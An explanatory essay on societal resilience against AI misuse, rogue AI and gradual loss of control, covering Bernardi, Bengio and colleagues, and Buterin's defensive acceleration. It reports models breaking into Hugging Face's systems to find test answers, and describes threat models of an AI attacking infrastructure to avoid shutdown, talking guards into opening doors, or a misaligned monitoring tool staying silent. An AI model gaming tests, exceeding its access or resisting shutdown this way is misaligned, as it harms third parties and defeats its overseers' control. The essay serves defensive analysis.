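# Societal defenses in cyber, bio and infrastructure against AI misuse and misaligned AI

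## What are societal defenses, and what are they meant to defend against?

Societal defenses are protections a society builds outside AI systems to limit the harm AI can do. Examples include software with fewer flaws, companies that check synthetic DNA orders before filling them, backup power for hospitals, vaccine stockpiles, and public bodies that collect accident reports. Most of these defenses existed long before modern AI. The newer argument is that they deserve far more effort now, because general-purpose AI systems (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can find flaws in software, give expert-level laboratory instructions and carry out tasks with little supervision.

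The argument has supporters who disagree about much else in AI. Some worry mainly about terrorists, some about AI itself, and some that people will gradually stop making important decisions.

### Misuse, rogue AI and gradual loss of control

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. For example, a small group with little training in biology might use step-by-step help from an AI model to produce a dangerous virus that it could never have made alone. This case is hypothetical, but several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This finding comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

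A rogue AI can cause harm without any person intending it. A misaligned AI is a system whose aims differ from those its developers and users intended, and a rogue AI is a misaligned one that acts against human control. The usual candidate is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running programs or using websites, with little or no human oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a security incident that occurred during an evaluation of its own models and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test they were taking, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. Cheating on a test is a trivial aim, but the models pursued it by breaking into another company's systems.

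In gradual loss of control, people lose real influence step by step, without any attack, as institutions come to depend on AI. A tax office might let an AI system draft its rulings, then issue them, then check them, because each step saves money and the rulings look better than before. Ten years later, the staff who could have spotted a bad ruling might have retired, leaving nobody who knows how to do the work without AI.

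These categories overlap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less control over AI. This would look like rogue AI to everyone except the person who gave the order.

The same paper defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The Hugging Face incident falls well short of that. According to the paper, loss of control requires an AI system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity, such as permission to run code on a power company's computers. Societal defenses mostly limit what an AI system can reach and how much damage it can do there, and do little to change its abilities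 or tendencies.

This definition fits a rogue AI better than it fits gradual loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues therefore distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which widespread reliance on AI for important decisions undermines it. Passive loss of control is the same as gradual loss of control, and their analysis mostly sets it aside. Experts disagree sharply about active loss of control. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet pose the risk but were improving in relevant areas. Their evidence was published before December 2025, some months before the Hugging Face incident.

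### Safeguards in the model, defenses in the world

Much of the work on AI risk focuses on the AI itself. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or release it in stages to more and more users. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) calls such measures capability-modifying interventions and contrasts them with adaptation, which takes an AI capability and its spread as given and changes the rest of society to reduce the harm. The contrast comes from climate policy, which distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

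One reason not to put all the effort into safeguards is that building AI keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a handful of large companies, but supervising every small developer in every country would be impractical, and most people would not want to live under a government that tried.

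Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out because they make the product worse. Users find wordings that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, which is called jailbreaking. Models also leak, and Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began offering it to researchers on request. Even a safeguard that works has a drawback, since a model that knows no virology, and so can't help a bioterrorist, is also useless to a medical student.

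Open-weight models make the problem worse. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that largely determine what it produces. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. This lets researchers study the model, small firms adapt it to minority languages or legal drafting, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use it, and a determined user can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that holds, open-weight models without safeguards will be able to do whatever closed models can do today within about a year. This lag, called the adaptation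 buffer, is the time defenders have to prepare. The report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also made societal resilience a research priority in its own right, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Safeguards on open-weight models can offer some protection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can resist later tampering ten times more effectively than protections added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. But a user can add what the developer left out. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of someone who combines a model with their own sensitive biological data. No change to the model prevents that, but a DNA supplier that screens its orders can still make it harder for the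 user to build a weapon.

Releasing model weights openly also helps defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that people who have the weights can build local defenses quickly, without depending on a central provider. Whether this lowers the overall risk depends on whether the defenses spread faster than attackers' access to better models. The same model could therefore be safe enough to release into a well-prepared society but too dangerous to release into an unprepared one. Nobody in this literature treats that as a reason to drop controls on the models themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for instance, describes societal preparation as a way to reinforce AI governance, not replace it.

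### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Safeguards act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Society can avoid harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend against the first harm when the use happens anyway, and remedy the damage when defense fails.

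Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages written for a particular victim. Suppose the criminal uses an AI model to write thousands of them to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company can avoid some of these attacks by making staff names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training employees to spot the messages, and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, false documents that the company has planted on its servers make the stolen material less useful to a foreign government that buys it.

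They then apply the scheme to three larger dangers.

| Danger | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation with AI-generated media | Criminal penalties for interference; proof that a human is behind each social media account | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image or video came from; tools that detect AI-generated content | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
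| Cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | International agreements on catching and prosecuting attackers; earlier detection of intruders | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; networks for sharing warnings | Compensation; spare and backup systems; rehearsed plans for rapid repair |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automation in high-stakes decisions | Human approval of such decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI systems from powerful roles; shared reports of failures |

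The scheme helps people think of measures and see where few exist. Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that these dangers are likely or that every measure is worth its cost.

In elections, the first harm is that voters are misled. Rerunning the vote can remedy this, and Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all held reruns. But a rerun does not stop politicians from dismissing genuine evidence as fabricated, which they can do once people know that convincing fakes exist.

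A cyberterrorist could get into a system or damage it through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in its software or hardware. A patch repairs such a flaw, but it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to patch. A system's attack surface is all the points at which someone could attack it. For example, a water pump that engineers can operate from home over the internet has a larger attack surface than one they must walk up to. Defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers use them, or they can reduce the attack surface. Hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without any help from AI, but that took the resources of a state. The fear is that AI will bring such attacks within reach of small groups that worry less about retaliation than states do. If an attack succeeds, the harm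 depends on whether hospitals have generators and whether the grid's operators have practiced restarting it.

The scheme fits AI decision-makers least well. The worry is that boards, ministries and military commands hand over decisions because AI seems better or cheaper, and that AI then audits AI because people can no longer follow the work. One defense that Bernardi and colleagues propose is heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is a model safeguard classed as a societal defense. Their remedy is for government agencies to "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That requires a government that has not itself come to depend on AI decision-makers.

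### Resilience and the balance between attack and defense

Recent policy writing groups these measures under the term resilience. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define it as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms". For example, a hospital can resist a cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. It can absorb the attack if its network is divided into segments, so that staff can shut off the infected part while backup systems keep critical work going. It recovers by restoring its records from offline copies without paying a ransom, and adapts by reporting what happened so that others can close the same gap. In the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, avoidance and defense fall roughly under resisting, and remedy under absorbing and recovering. The four-part definition adds adaptation, which means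 that society should change after one attack to prepare for the next.

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" a little differently, to mean the capacity to keep running a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, putting it in place and measuring whether it worked. A country with full stockpiles but no way of noticing a new kind of threat would do well on much of the four-part definition but badly on this one.

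Problems in one system can also undo the preparations made in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most of these measures are in an AI context, and their examples come from older, non-AI risks. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses one such example, road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drunk driving. The example suggests that adaptation can reduce harm but can take a long time, since cars had been killing people for decades by 1970.

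How well societal defenses work depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how many resources a successful attack takes compared with a successful defense. AI can help both sides. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that is useful both to companies that want to patch them and to criminals who want to exploit them first. Defensive acceleration is a program that aims to shift the balance toward defenders by speeding up the technologies that favor them. For cyberattacks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. For biological threats, they cite a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

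## Why would one defense help whatever the source of the harm?

A terrorist group, a hostile state and a rogue AI would want different things. But each would have to act on the physical world to kill large numbers of people or bring a country to a halt, and the ways to do that are limited. An attacker can exploit flaws in software, release a pathogen (a virus, bacterium or other agent that causes disease), or take control of the supply of power, water or food. Closing one of these routes stops anyone who tries to use it. If a water company fixes a flaw in the software that runs its pumps, it keeps out any teenager, army or AI system that would have used that flaw, without needing to know which of them might attack.

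Defenses that help regardless of the source of harm are appealing in large part because governments can adopt them before experts agree on which danger is the most serious. Experts disagree sharply about this and might take a long time to settle it.

Bernardi and colleagues include the same idea in their account of avoidance. Society can limit access to the resources an attack requires, or to the actuators that carry it out, such as the motor that opens a valve. These limits apply to an AI system as much as to a person using one, and Bernardi and colleagues note that some cases of lost control have no user at all. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can refuse a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a person or an AI agent placed the order.

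*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broadest case. It distinguishes containing a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) where developers build it from stopping it when it tries to do harm. It argues that stopping the harm would protect people from both a misaligned superintelligence and one that faithfully served a terrorist, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Stopping the harm would also remove the existential risk from open models. Aligning an AI with its developers' aims can't do that, because someone who has the weights can train those aims out again. These benefits depend on the defenses working, and the commentary is skeptical of those proposed so far.

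It also depends on a rogue AI using the same routes as people. A patient AI might wait for a better option than a risky attack on a power grid. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an early misaligned AI might not wait. It might expect its developers to shut it down, and so prefer an attack that would probably fail to certain defeat. It might overrate its chances. Or it might have an aim well short of takeover, as the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Any such AI could well attack through weaknesses in existing infrastructure or weapons, much as a human attacker would.

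### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the world faces a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe: 4% from misuse, 3% from rogue AI and 3% from gradual loss of control. Governments and companies then harden software, disease defenses and utilities.

Suppose 90% of the misuse catastrophes would have come through those routes, since terrorists mostly need a pathogen or a software flaw. The share is 60% for rogue AI, which might also gain power by persuading people or making itself useful, and only 10% for gradual loss of control, which usually involves no attack. Suppose also that hardening stops half of the misuse and half of the gradual loss of control that come through these routes, but only a fifth of the rogue AI cases, because a rogue AI may be more skilled than a terrorist. Multiplying across each row gives the number of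 chances that hardening removes.

| Source of catastrophe | Chances in 100 | Share through hardened routes | Share of those stopped | Chances removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 4 | 90% | 50% | 1.80 |
| Rogue AI | 3 | 60% | 20% | 0.36 |
| Gradual loss of control | 3 | 10% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Total | 10 | | | 2.31 |

Hardening lowers the total risk from 10 chances in 100 to 7.69. It helps against every danger in the table, but 78% of the benefit comes from reducing the misuse risk. It removes 45% of the misuse risk, 12% of the risk from rogue AI and 5% of the risk from gradual loss of control. Someone who hears only that it "works against all three" could badly overrate how much it helps against rogue AI and gradual loss of control.

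Attackers also adapt. If a third of the catastrophes that hardening blocks happen anyway by some other route, the gain shrinks from 2.31 chances to 1.54. Using the same third for every row is a simplification, because a small group that has spent two years learning to grow one virus may have no other method to try, while a capable AI could try several at once. If so, an even larger share of the benefit would come from preventing misuse.

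The value of hardening also depends on the mix of dangers. Someone who worries mainly about rogue AI might split the same 10 chances into 1 from misuse, 6 from rogue AI and 3 from gradual loss of control. If nothing else changes, hardening then removes 1.32 chances instead of 2.31, before any substitution. A research program, also hypothetical, that halves the risk from rogue AI and does nothing else would remove 1.5 chances on the original split and 3 on the new one. If the two cost the same, hardening is the better buy for the person who fears misuse but not for the one who fears rogue AI.

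Hardening a route that human attackers and misaligned AI share helps whichever of them attacks, so we can know it is useful without predicting the attacker. But we still have to guess where the danger will come from to decide how to divide a budget between hardening and work on AI systems themselves.

### What the argument needs

How much one defense helps depends on whether the dangers share a route, whether attackers can easily switch to another, whether the defense works regardless of who the attacker is, and whether there is time to build it.

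Gradual loss of control mostly fails to meet the condition of a shared route. A tax office that hands its rulings to an AI system one step at a time does so by signing a contract, without anyone exploiting a flaw or breaking in. The measures that Bernardi and colleagues propose for this danger, such as limits on automation and protection for whistleblowers, have little in common with the ones they propose for cyberterrorism. The closest match is that both lists include some way of sharing information about attacks or failures. In practice there is some overlap, since a utility that trains its staff to run the pumps by hand in case of a cyberattack also keeps people who could manage without AI, but this covers a small part of the problem.

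Attackers blocked by one defense can often switch to manipulating a person, because most routes involve one somewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary responds to a paper by researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who suggested that practical safeguards might hold even against a superintelligence. They considered safeguards such as encryption and air gaps, which cut a system off from outside networks. The commentary objects that the malware Stuxnet has already crossed an air gap, and that an attacker need not break encryption if it can manipulate someone who holds the key. RAND's answer is to require several people to act together. Suppose an AI could talk any one guard into opening a door one time in ten. Three guards who decided independently would all give way one time in a thousand. But guards in the same building often trust the same people, so a convincing forged order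 from their boss might fool all three at once.

New science could also create a way of causing harm that nobody has thought to defend against. The commentary gives the example of the atomic bomb, which encryption would not have stopped.

According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen their orders under the US government's AI Action Plan. On its own, this rule leaves a gap, because buyers without federal funding can still use suppliers that don't screen. The rule still has some value if those suppliers are slower, more expensive or easier for the police to watch, since blocking one route is pointless only when a substitute is nearly as good.

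Bernardi and colleagues borrow a distinction from military strategy between deterrence by denial, which makes an attack hard to carry out, and deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the attacker afterwards. A software patch is a form of denial and works against any attacker. Punishment depends on who the attacker is. The threat of prison does not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and it is unclear what it would mean to an AI system. Punishment can still reduce the risk from rogue AI indirectly, by making companies more careful about what they deploy, but it does much less about gradual loss of control, where there may be no culprit.

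Some measures that look like denial depend on who the attacker is too. For example, the arms manufacturer plants false documents on its servers. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that governments make working for a foreign power less attractive to engineers whose knowledge is hard to write down. These measures hinder a state that wants to copy a weapon, but they wouldn't hinder an AI agent that broke in to use the manufacturer's computers.

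Defenses that run on AI are also vulnerable to flaws in the underlying models. Goemans and colleagues warn of monoculture, in which a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in one of them turns up everywhere. If the tool guarding a network and the AI attacking it are copies of the same model, they may share blind spots, and a misaligned tool might not report the attack. A tool that works well against criminals could therefore fail against a rogue AI for reasons that tests against criminals would not reveal.

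People who support hardening disagree most about how much time there is to do it. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary argues that the repeated security checks the RAND researchers want could take years, which would be far too slow if AI progress is fast or even moderately fast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, with transformative effects taking decades, which would leave time to rebuild a good deal.

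The deadline is more definite for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall the weights. *Beyond the Binary* therefore calls for building resilience "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". It cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Singapore Consensus gives a more recent and shorter estimate, but the two may not measure the same thing, so the difference is only weak evidence that the lag is shrinking. Goemans and colleagues give a reason to expect less time than the lag suggests, which is that a weaker model can make up some of the difference by doing more computing on each question. Someone who can pay for that computing might not have to wait for the next release. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally superior Gemini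 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

### Who endorses the argument, and for which dangers

Most of the argument's supporters are mainly concerned with misuse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closest to a broad expert endorsement. It describes societal resilience as preparing and hardening society for "failures and misuse", and failures can include an AI system going wrong without anyone intending it. Its goals include preparing for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, shifting the balance in each field toward defenders, and helping institutions recover from disruption. It also calls for companies and countries to pool reports of AI incidents, as rival aircraft makers pool accident data. But the preparation it calls most urgent, for the coming months, is against AI-enabled terrorism.

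The Consensus treats loss of control differently. In its summary for policymakers, the priorities for cyber misuse include faster patching of critical infrastructure, and those for biological and chemical weapons include screening DNA orders. The priorities for loss of control are better tests of models, reasoning that humans can read and monitor, trustworthy AI overseers, and more outside knowledge of how companies use AI internally. None of these would harden a power grid or a hospital. The contributors recognize that AI's effects on work, education and politics are growing rapidly and are diffuse and hard to study, but on these they ask for research into the effects and into what governments and companies could do about them.

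The same gap appears in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), the most developed attempt to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It proposes scoring a country on three things. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a dense population. Coping capacity is what the country can use immediately after a shock, such as medical stockpiles, emergency services and trained security staff. Adaptive capacity covers policies that change the risk over years, such as training more security workers or requiring screening of DNA orders. An assessor picks proxy indicators for each, using public statistics, expert judgment or questionnaires.

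Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia with public data and found the measurement difficult. Nobody has defined how resilient a country ought to be, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, and they did not attempt an overall score. Many of their sources were international rankings, which show only how a country compares with others. A health security index published enough detail to be useful, but they found no equivalent for cybersecurity. They still identified some gaps, including in stockpiles for health emergencies, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and how well government agencies follow good security practice.

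The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control but left it out because "definitions that enable societal capacity assessment remain underdeveloped". They suggest that later versions could cover it, along with over-reliance on AI and the resulting loss of skills. The existing indicators vary in how useful they would be for assessing vulnerability to rogue AI. How quickly organizations install patches matters whoever attacks, but the presence of extremist or terrorist groups, which they suggest as an indicator of biological and chemical vulnerability, matters only if the attackers are people.

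Goemans and colleagues also endorse resilience mainly as a way to hinder malicious actors, though they mention one danger that can arise without malice, financial instability caused by many AI agents trading at once. They add that the UK government's AI Security Institute has started a program to study how people use AI in the real world, partly to understand such risks.

Some people who doubt much of the case for extreme AI risk also endorse resilience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands, "is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Resilience spreads the defenses across society, so no single failure undoes them all. The essay makes this argument about misuse. The argument also fits a little awkwardly with the shared-route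 argument, which is attractive because the routes are few. A route that runs through a handful of companies, as the supply of synthetic DNA largely does, is easier to defend but is itself something of a chokepoint. Software flaws, by contrast, are spread over millions of systems, and no one organization can fix them all.

In slides on the World Bank's website, the computer scientist Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, calls resilience "the best defense against catastrophic risks", without limiting this to misuse. His idea of resilience includes a free press and equitable labor markets as well as closing routes to harm. These might well slow a gradual loss of control, since a newspaper can report that a ministry no longer understands its own decisions. But they would do so by strengthening institutions, and a country could have all of them and still leave its water pumps open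 to anyone on the internet.

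## What is defensive acceleration, and does it pick out the right technologies?

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the program of speeding up technologies that favor defenders. It proposes which defenses a society should build first and who should run them, preferring those that work without a powerful central authority.

### From differential development to d/acc

Defensive acceleration starts from the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters. A country is safer if it can already make vaccines within weeks when amateurs learn to alter viruses than if it gains that ability afterwards. In the early 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle further in 2022.

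Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea its new name in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto praising technology and markets, and a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was calling for faster progress almost everywhere. Buterin shared much of this enthusiasm. He pointed out that the rise in life expectancy over the past century is much larger than the dips caused by both world wars. But he thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit would not find the right direction by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became competitive after decades of deliberate funding.

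Buterin had already paid for some defensive work. In 2024 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had received a huge gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, during the 2021 bubble. He gave a large part of it to a Covid relief group in India, expecting it to fetch $25 million at most, and the group sold it for about $470 million. Over half of the money went to Covid response and medical infrastructure in India, and some went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease.

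The essay soon attracted people who wanted to build things. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a program for defensive companies in 2024. That November, Devcon (2024), the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day d/acc summit with sessions on topics ranging from cryptographic security to longevity.

### What the d stands for

The "d" in d/acc stands for several words. Defensive technologies make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Decentralized ones don't require everyone to depend on a single authority. Democratic ones let ordinary people share in decisions, including decisions about what is true. Differential means speeding up some technologies more than others. *d/acc* (2025), Buterin's January review of the idea, combines the words as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration".

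Buterin defends the combination by considering what happens when one part is missing. Decentralized technology with no preference for defense leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a protector who offers safety and then never gives up power. Centralized defense fails if the central authority is itself the danger. A country that halts progress for safety loses the benefits and falls behind anyone who cheats. Buterin grants that some halts have worked, including the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons so far, but he doubts that they can work forever.

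He sorts defenses into four domains. The first two protect bodies and buildings, and the other two protect computers and beliefs.

| Domain | Main threats | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, home solar power, local food production |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, wastewater testing, open-source vaccines |
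| Cyber | Hacking, where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs of identity |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Fact-checking by users, prediction markets, scam warnings |

In the physical domain, he prioritizes resilient infrastructure over missile defense because he expects most deaths from a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than from the blast and radiation.

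His favorite information defense is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to other people's posts. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide what counts as a correction. Community Notes tries to separate a note's quality from its partisan appeal. As Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours, the software fits two numbers to each note, its helpfulness and its polarity, and two to each user, their friendliness (how readily they approve of any note) and their polarity. Roughly, it models a vote like this:

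vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that right-leaning users have a polarity of +1, left-leaning users have −1, and everyone's friendliness is zero. A partisan note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a polarity of 0.8 scores 0.9 with the right and −0.7 with the left. A factual note with a helpfulness of 0.6 and no polarity scores 0.6 with both. If 90% of voters lean right, the partisan note has the higher average score, 0.74 against 0.6. Community Notes would still rank the factual note higher because it ranks notes by helpfulness. Buterin likes this system because no official decides which side is right. He also acknowledges problems, including that notes during the war in Gaza sometimes appeared a day after a false post, when most readers had already made up their minds.

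### Why Buterin wants a world that favors defense

Easier defense means fewer people die, and Buterin says it also helps free and democratic governments do better. His main example is Switzerland, where mountains keep invaders out and cantons and referendums hold much of the power. Another is Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where stateless societies long held out against the kingdoms below. On the Eurasian steppe, where there was little to hide behind, people had to conquer or be conquered. When attack is easy, he argues, a period of war of all against all probably follows, and then rule by the strongest.

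This mechanism is plausible, but a few examples can't establish it. Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit, and North Korea is mountainous too. Castles are a harder case for him, since they were excellent defenses but mostly protected lords. Buterin recognizes this and says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like feudal castles. But then easy defense does not produce freedom unless ordinary people can afford it. An air filter in every school meets that condition better than a bunker for the head of state.

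Buterin also argues that reducing vulnerability is safer than relying on one dominant power to keep order. Enthusiasm for American military technology, for example, assumes that America will stay both dominant and good. Someone who trusts their own government with that much power might feel differently if the government were chosen at random from the world's major ones. Buterin supported this argument with social media polls, in which respondents chose between a ten-year delay to advanced AI and a monopoly on it for one group. A majority preferred delay in all nine polls, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that people who follow the founder of a decentralized currency are likely to dislike central control. The polls are therefore weak evidence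 of what the general public prefers.

### Slowing down the most advanced AI

Buterin calls d/acc a more selective branch of e/acc, but the two disagree about the most capable AI. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 10% in 2023 and at 8% or 9% in 2024. In his first essay, he asked whether agreements to ban research on extremely advanced AI might prove more popular than plans to monopolize it, but he offered no strategy for slowing anything down. Critics concerned with AI safety objected that faster vaccines and better software would be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but would arrive too late if it were five.

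Buterin found this the most compelling objection and answered it in *d/acc* with two proposals. One is legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI. He suggests extending it to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, so the operator of a badly secured data center could be liable if an AI broke in and used it to cause a catastrophe. That would give the operator a reason to harden the data center against every attacker.

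The other, for use only if liability is not enough, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work on every machine or none, so nobody could exempt a favored country or army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

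This mechanism is surprisingly centralized for an approach that favors decentralization, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. Buterin defends it because it treats everyone equally and does little harm until someone uses it. He also regards it as temporary. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, so a pause helps only if people use it to build defenses.

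### Can anyone sort technologies into offensive and defensive?

Buterin admits that the categories have unclear boundaries, as ideas like freedom do. He classes nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral. Nielsen thinks classifying technologies is much harder than that. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. Asking whether a technology can kill or save people isn't enough either, since a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine, and nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Nielsen often finds it clearer to ask whose interests a technology serves, though people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are helping.

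Whether a technology favors defense can also change over time. Tools that find software vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders at first, but Buterin argues that they will eventually favor defense, because developers will run them on every program before release and fix what they find. This assumes that someone still maintains the software. The same tools mostly help the attacker when the target is a ten-year-old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

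Research on pathogens is harder still to classify. Scientists sometimes alter a virus to learn which changes would make it spread more easily. The results could help them prepare a vaccine, but they could also help someone else make a weapon, and a laboratory accident could start an outbreak. Buterin counts such research among the possible causes of Covid, whose origin remains disputed.

A more useful test is what would happen if everyone had the technology, including the worst people. Hardly anyone would be worse off if every terrorist group had air filters, but everyone would be if every terrorist group had a list of the mutations that make bird flu spread between people. This is close to the standard in *d/acc*, which favors tools that are naturally better for building and protecting than for destroying. The test works well for filters, backup power and secure logins, but badly for knowledge,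 because anyone can put knowledge to a new use.

Identifying defensive technologies becomes harder once people benefit from the label. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he praises a goal, Ethereum developers tend to change about 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as serving it. AI companies could do the same by calling their next model a defensive project. Some people who use the d/acc label already describe their focus as offense. To avoid this, a funder would have to ask for evidence of fewer infections or break-ins, since almost anyone can describe their work as defensive.

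Even perfectly identifying the right technologies would not get them built. Nielsen's main economic objection is that safety is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. The 2023 essay does not explain how to change the market, but the 2025 essay makes a start with liability and new ways of funding open-source projects.

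### Can strength in one domain make up for weakness in another?

The cryptographer Wei Dai argued that AI itself probably favors offense, because it would speed up research in every field at once, and a single field that strongly favored attackers might be enough to destroy civilization. When 80,000 Hours raised this with Buterin, he replied that domains where defense is strong can compensate for those where it is weak. Cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago.

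But a strong defense only compensates for weakness elsewhere if it blocks the same attack. Clean indoor air partly makes up for viruses becoming easier to design, because an airborne virus still has to travel through the air. Better passwords don't stop someone who already has the virus. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one field carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and three others carry 2% each, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 25%, and perfect defenses in the three safer fields would only lower it to 20%.

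The history of cannons is also reassuring partly because societies survived the loss of castles and towns and eventually built better fortifications. Wei Dai worries about a loss that leaves nobody to adapt. Buterin accepts that the transition could be rough even if technology ends up favoring defenders, and that certain fields may have to slow down.

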